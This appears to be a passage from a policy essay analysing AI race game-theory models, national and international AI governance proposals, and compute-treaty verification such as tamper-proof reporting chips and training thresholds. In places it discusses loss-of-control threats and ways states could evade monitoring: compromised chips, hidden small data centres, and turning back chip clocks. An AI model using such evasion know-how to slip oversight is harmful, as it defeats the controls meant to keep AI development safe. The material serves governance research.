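Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma in a different way. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the added risks, which leaves it a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Even then, racing is never worse than holding back. Restraint is better only when they raise its value from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and perhaps deterrence. Their result depends on this last step, which someone who doubts that the United States and China can cooperate will reject.

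Another argument is that a rival's choice isn't fixed. A country that starts racing gives its rival a reason to do the same, so a government that treats a race as inevitable can cause one.

### When the prize is also the danger

Katzke and Futerman try to refute the case for racing while accepting its assumptions. They grant that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this, then examine what else would follow. Their paper is one of the few that cite Bengio's essay, though only in a footnote to the view that countries must cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make similar arguments without citing the essay.

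If ASI would give a decisive advantage, China would see an American ASI project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project finished. Spying could prevent this by letting China keep up, but then the United States would lose the lead it was racing for. If American security was good enough to stop the spies, war would become more likely. Loss of control would also be more likely. Rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, so ASI would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave researchers the least time to work out how to control it. Even a project that avoided war and loss of control would leave a few people with enormous power within the United States.

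The argument about speed is the most convincing of these because it turns the main reason for racing into a reason for fear. The argument about war is weaker. Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that many politicians still regard as science fiction. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, or during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

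Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma and that checks on a treaty could be "far from perfect" and still work. How imperfect the checks can be depends on the payoffs. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will too. In the illustration above with a 10% risk in any race, it would need to be more than 67% sure. Nobody has measured any of these payoffs, so the claim that weak checks would be enough depends on the guess that mutual restraint is ten times better than a mutual race.

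They also describe a case in which leaders would race despite the risk. American leaders might see a 10% chance of losing control of their own ASI, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the US stops. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will go ahead.

### Four outcomes and an assumed risk

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more detailed model in May 2026. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to get ASI first, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much winning matters, how uncertain the technology is and how bad a catastrophe would be. There are four possibilities:

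- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both will pause if they trust each other, and both will race if they don't.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched enemies, with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas put the boundary between Preemption and Trust where a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Safe Harmony begins where it is about 8.9 times as bad. Someone who thinks ASI could kill everyone might well choose a ratio far above both, though a general who regards defeat as nearly as bad as extinction might not. More uncertainty about the technology lowers both boundaries, because neither side can count on winning a sprint.

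The 15% is a judgement based on expert surveys, which Roussel and colleagues warn are very uncertain. Their model also favours pausing by assuming that a state that pauses and still wins gets ASI with no risk. They argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, but they cite government actions from 2023 and 2024. President Trump revoked one of these, Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025.

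Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. In October 2025 the institute published a statement, which Bengio signed, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. This connection is a reason to check the paper's assumptions carefully, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and the work by Rendall and colleagues, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups.

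### Whether China is racing

These models don't show what the other side is actually doing. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's leaders don't talk in public as if they were trying to build it first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found the story of a Chinese race for dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States hasn't consistently acted like a country in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions.

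This is evidence about public behaviour, which might look much the same if there were a secret programme. Chinese companies are ambitious. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. But a company's plan isn't a national race, and if Rendall and colleagues are right, an American crash programme would be more likely to start a race than to win one already under way. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped.

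### What the winner would get

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, questions how much a country would gain by winning the race. In his chapter for RAND, he argues that even ASI would be unlikely to cancel nuclear deterrence. A first strike would have to destroy or disable nearly all of an enemy's weapons at once, and nobody could test such a complicated operation beforehand. The defender could choose its plans at random or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon expects a country that fell behind in AI to have similar protection.

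Fearon's argument helps the opponents of racing more than its supporters, because it makes losing less frightening. In the illustration, if nuclear weapons raised the payoff of a state that abstains alone from 0 to 1, a state would stay out of a rival's race once a second racer added five percentage points of risk, instead of ten. But the argument also weakens Katzke and Futerman's reason for expecting a war and Bengio's already doubtful claim about global dominance. It doesn't address the risk of losing control of AGI, and Fearon says he has no considered view on that.

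He also writes that racing would make little sense even if ASI could do almost anything, because no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a state might attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

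### Six weeks of restraint

At the end of November 2026, Amodei, who had argued for democratic superiority in AI, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The purpose was to improve security and alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

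Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even if the true figure is five times higher, that is about two weeks at most. The delay doesn't bind other companies, so it could achieve much more only if they followed. In a trust dilemma, a company that holds back gives its rivals some evidence that they can hold back too, but a six-week delay is weak evidence when the company plans to start training again in January.

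## Safety research, government control, shared laboratories and treaty verification

Bengio wants to address each threat without making the others worse. That is hard even with safety research, the least controversial of his four proposals.

### Safety research and the problem of sharing it

Bengio calls for large, urgent investment in research on AI whose safety guarantees would still hold for AGI and ASI, with results before any company reaches AGI. He expects this research to help mainly against attacks, manipulation and loss of control. Regulation could push companies to do some of it, for example by clarifying when developers are liable for major harm. But he suspects that non-profits would do it better, because they have fewer conflicts of interest.

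Deciding what to share is difficult partly because some safety research could also help attackers. For example, a program that judges whether a proposed change to a virus is dangerous must predict what the change would do, and an attacker could use the same program to look for the change that spreads fastest. Bengio recognises this, writing that better prediction of harm "requires advances in capabilities". He would share some results worldwide, such as general methods for evaluating risk, and hold others back, but he doesn't say who would decide. Even evaluation methods can be risky to publish, because someone could use a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon to train a model that does.

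Bengio's own laboratory faces this problem. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, which will have no memory or goals and will act as a check on other models, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. LawZero (2025) also expects it to help with scientific research and drug discovery, so it would be capable as well as safe. An AI without goals has no reason of its own to resist shutdown, but someone could build an agent around it by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim, then carrying out the answers. A careless competitor could also decline to use it.

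LawZero reportedly started with about US$30 million from donors. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named its work as a possible area of cooperation, and on 16 September LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments had committed up to C$300 million. That figure is a maximum, although BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) treats the whole amount as secured. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. The sum is large for a safety laboratory but less than 0.05% of what companies worldwide invested in AI in 2025.

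LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from governments and markets. It will now rely heavily on two governments, and in July it accepted donated computing power from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026), which profits from the race for AGI by selling chips. There is no sign that any funder has interfered, but Canada's AI minister has already praised the project for building AI "on Canadian terms".

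### Government control

When Bengio wrote the essay, private companies did all frontier AI development. He wants governments to see much more of this work and to control it, through regulation or something stronger. He thinks outright nationalisation is unlikely and suggests a partnership, with most frontier work "under a secured governmental umbrella" and companies selling safe spin-off products. For this he cites a September 2024 Washington Post column by David Ignatius, whose model was Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

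Los Alamos was a partnership of sorts, since the University of California ran it under a government contract. It is a less encouraging example of security, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb.

Bengio claims that a partnership would help with all four threats, including concentrated power. This is hard to accept, because a government would be even better placed than a company to abuse ASI. He replies that new checks and balances must stop any person, company or government from using ASI for its own benefit, "up to and including a self-coup". This requirement is right, but he doesn't describe any checks that would meet it.

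In the United States, Congress put strong checks on who made nuclear weapons and much weaker ones on who could use them. In 1946, it transferred the atomic programme from the army to a civilian commission and set up a joint committee to oversee it, but a president can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Checks on ASI would have to cover its use, for instance by requiring a court or a second agency to approve certain orders before the system carries them out.

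So far, the United States has done more to increase its visibility into AI development than its control over it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

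Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
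- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Bengio asked for, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would begin in mid-2028 at the earliest. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers before then, in 2027.

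### Laboratories governed by several states

Other countries may fear a national AGI project even if its own government supervises it well. Bengio therefore proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries, each governed jointly by several states. Governments would fund the laboratories, which would operate at arm's length from them. Joint governance should make it harder for one country to create a rogue AI or attack another with ASI, and having several laboratories should keep any one from holding all the power.

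Bengio draws on two examples, the particle physics laboratory CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. He mistakenly calls both "non-governmental". They are intergovernmental organisations, which states created by treaty and govern through representatives, so disputes involving their members affect them. In 2024, for example, CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse because of the invasion of Ukraine.

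Neither CERN nor the IAEA fits AGI well. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Publishing the mass of a particle is harmless, but a laboratory that published how to build ASI would defeat its own purpose. The IAEA deals with dangerous technology, but the main nuclear treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to it. An AI treaty would need inspectors to examine the leading powers above all.

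Miles Brundage, who likes the idea of a "CERN for AI", thinks the main obstacle is "the lack of a detailed plan". In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he lists what remains undecided, including which countries would join, what they and the companies would gain, how the members would make decisions and who could sell the results. In his sketch, a small but growing coalition first builds data centres secure against the most capable states. It then agrees on how to make AI safe before building systems far beyond human ability.

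Another important difference is that Brundage wants a single project far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken, whereas Bengio wants several laboratories so that power is spread out. Anyone who captured the single project would gain a great deal. Spies would have more places to steal from if there were several laboratories, and the laboratories might start racing each other. Brundage says he isn't sure his plan is right, and Bengio discusses the network in only one sentence of his essay.

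LawZero is perhaps the closest thing to a first step. It has money from two governments and plans to have offices in two countries. But it is an independent safety laboratory, and its funders aren't trying to develop AGI together.

### What nuclear treaties show about verification

Bengio argues that countries won't sign an AGI treaty, or that it won't work, unless they can verify compliance. He says verification made past nuclear treaties possible, which is partly true. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. The 1972 arms limits relied on satellites to count missile launchers, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side's inspectors visit the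 other's bases.

But states have signed treaties they couldn't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a large secret biological weapons programme. Bengio is therefore wrong that states must be able to verify a treaty before they sign it, though the Soviet example supports his view that a treaty without verification may not restrain anyone.

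The 1963 treaty also shows that negotiators can design a ban around what they can already check. Bengio therefore goes too far when he writes that compliance with *any* AI agreement would be "impossible to assess". *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection of chips as an established method. It also describes a newer method, in which a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply reaches the server within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres.

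Production is even easier to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could have verified compliance with a ban on very large new data centres in 2024. Bengio's complaint is justified for activity inside a data centre, which is much harder to verify without exposing the owner's secrets.

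### Chips that report on their own use

Bengio hopes that hardware can solve this problem. He cites early work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, an idea that came from David Dalrymple, whom Bengio thanks for comments on the essay. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe a fuller version in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller chip called a guarantee processor. This processor would monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip, and could sign statements about it with a secret digital key. Processors across a data centre could combine their records into one statement, for example that a company trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations. An inspector could check the signature without seeing the model, the data or the exact number of operations.

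If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that wipes the key, so the chip could no longer sign anything. It might also blow tiny fuses to destroy the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock among the processor's other needs, because without one an owner could keep using an expired licence by turning back the time.

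Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest taking apart one in every thousand, chosen at random. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised chip if a state had slipped in 1,000, and about a 10% chance if it had slipped in 100. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, but a thief might need only one to copy an existing model.

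The power to change the rules could rest with anyone from a chip's owner to a group of states. In one kind of agreement, the chips would only report, and states would respond to violations themselves. In another, the chips would block forbidden work, and their rules could change only if all or most member states signed the new ones. The second kind stops a government from suddenly abandoning the treaty, and it would give smaller states a real say. But a state that secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign a fix, leaving every other country bound by them. Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report would probably make a treaty more stable, because the other side could respond to cheating at once.

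The speed of that response affects whether a state gains by breaking the treaty. Suppose the present balance of power is worth 1 to a state, winning a race is worth 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If breaking the treaty first gives the state a 75% chance of winning, assuming no catastrophe, then breaking it has a higher expected value than complying only when the risk of catastrophe is below about 11%. If slow detection raises the chance of winning to 95%, that threshold rises to about 30%.

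A chip cannot detect its user's intent, since the same computation can find a software flaw for someone who wants to repair it or exploit it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but they wrote in 2025 that achieving high security could take several years. They would start with simpler measures, such as locks, seals and cameras.

### Why a fixed limit erodes

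Most proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the top speed of an Nvidia H100. If a company uses 40% of that capacity for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is

$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^6 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{25}$$

If better algorithms then make training ten times as efficient, 1,000 chips can produce an equally capable model in the same 100 days. The run takes only 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a treaty limit set at the old figure would no longer stop it. Efficiency has been roughly tripling each year, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about two years.

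The smaller facility is also easier to hide. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of a treaty do. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI wasn't looking for small data centres and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could surely find more.

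### The "dead zone" and a draft treaty

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to RAND's collection with Perry World House, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and are hard to separate. A state could hide a military project behind a civilian one, and inspections thorough enough to expose it would also reveal industrial and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military systems recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware or digital watermarks.

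The opposite approach is to ban dangerous training for everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they presented at IASEAI'26, a conference on safe and ethical AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitors those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

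The table shows how quickly different numbers of chips would reach those thresholds, using the same speed and 40% utilisation as before.

| Chips | Time to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |

A hidden group of 1,000 chips, which satellites might well miss, could complete a banned training run in a month. Sixteen chips would need five years for the same run, which makes the low limit look less extreme. But after three more years of efficiency gains at the same rate, they could match the result of today's five-year run in about 67 days, which is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes training more efficient.

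Their treaty avoids part of the dead zone, because inspectors don't have to work out whether a training run is military if it is illegal whatever its purpose. Secrecy remains a problem because inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, which Scher and colleagues admit could leak sensitive information. The cartel would be less intrusive, but it would do little about an AI that escapes control in an ordinary commercial laboratory.

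The research ban is the draft's weakest part. Scher and colleagues hope to enforce it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That small number is less reassuring now that AI systems do much of the research, because governments would also have to monitor what those systems were working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan the systems' inputs and outputs for banned research. Companies could add this software fairly easily, but proving to foreign inspectors that it covered everything would be much harder.

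Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but acknowledge that the political will did not exist. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about arms control is therefore a good guide to what governments are likely to accept, but less so to what they could verify if frightened enough.

### Bengio's move towards prohibition

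In his 2024 essay, Bengio asks what kind of organisation should develop AGI and ASI. He also wrote in July 2024 that a perfectly coordinated world could avoid dangerous experiments, even if nobody had worked out how to control AI. In October 2025, he signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, which makes "strong public buy-in" one of the conditions for lifting the ban. This is compatible with the essay because the ban could end, but he was now asking that nobody build ASI yet.

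Bengio took a similar position in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026. He said that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. He wanted developers to have to convince independent experts that a system is safe to train and to release. He also asked for licences, compulsory liability insurance, incident reports and international agreements. The essay had warned of a race that everyone "could lose", but he now called it "a race where everyone loses". He didn't mention jointly governed laboratories or explain how countries would verify an agreement.

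The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have agreed on very little. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

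The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Such an agreement would also be very hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighs a machine's recommendations or simply approves them all. Neither government has announced a limit on training or a right to inspect the other's data centres.
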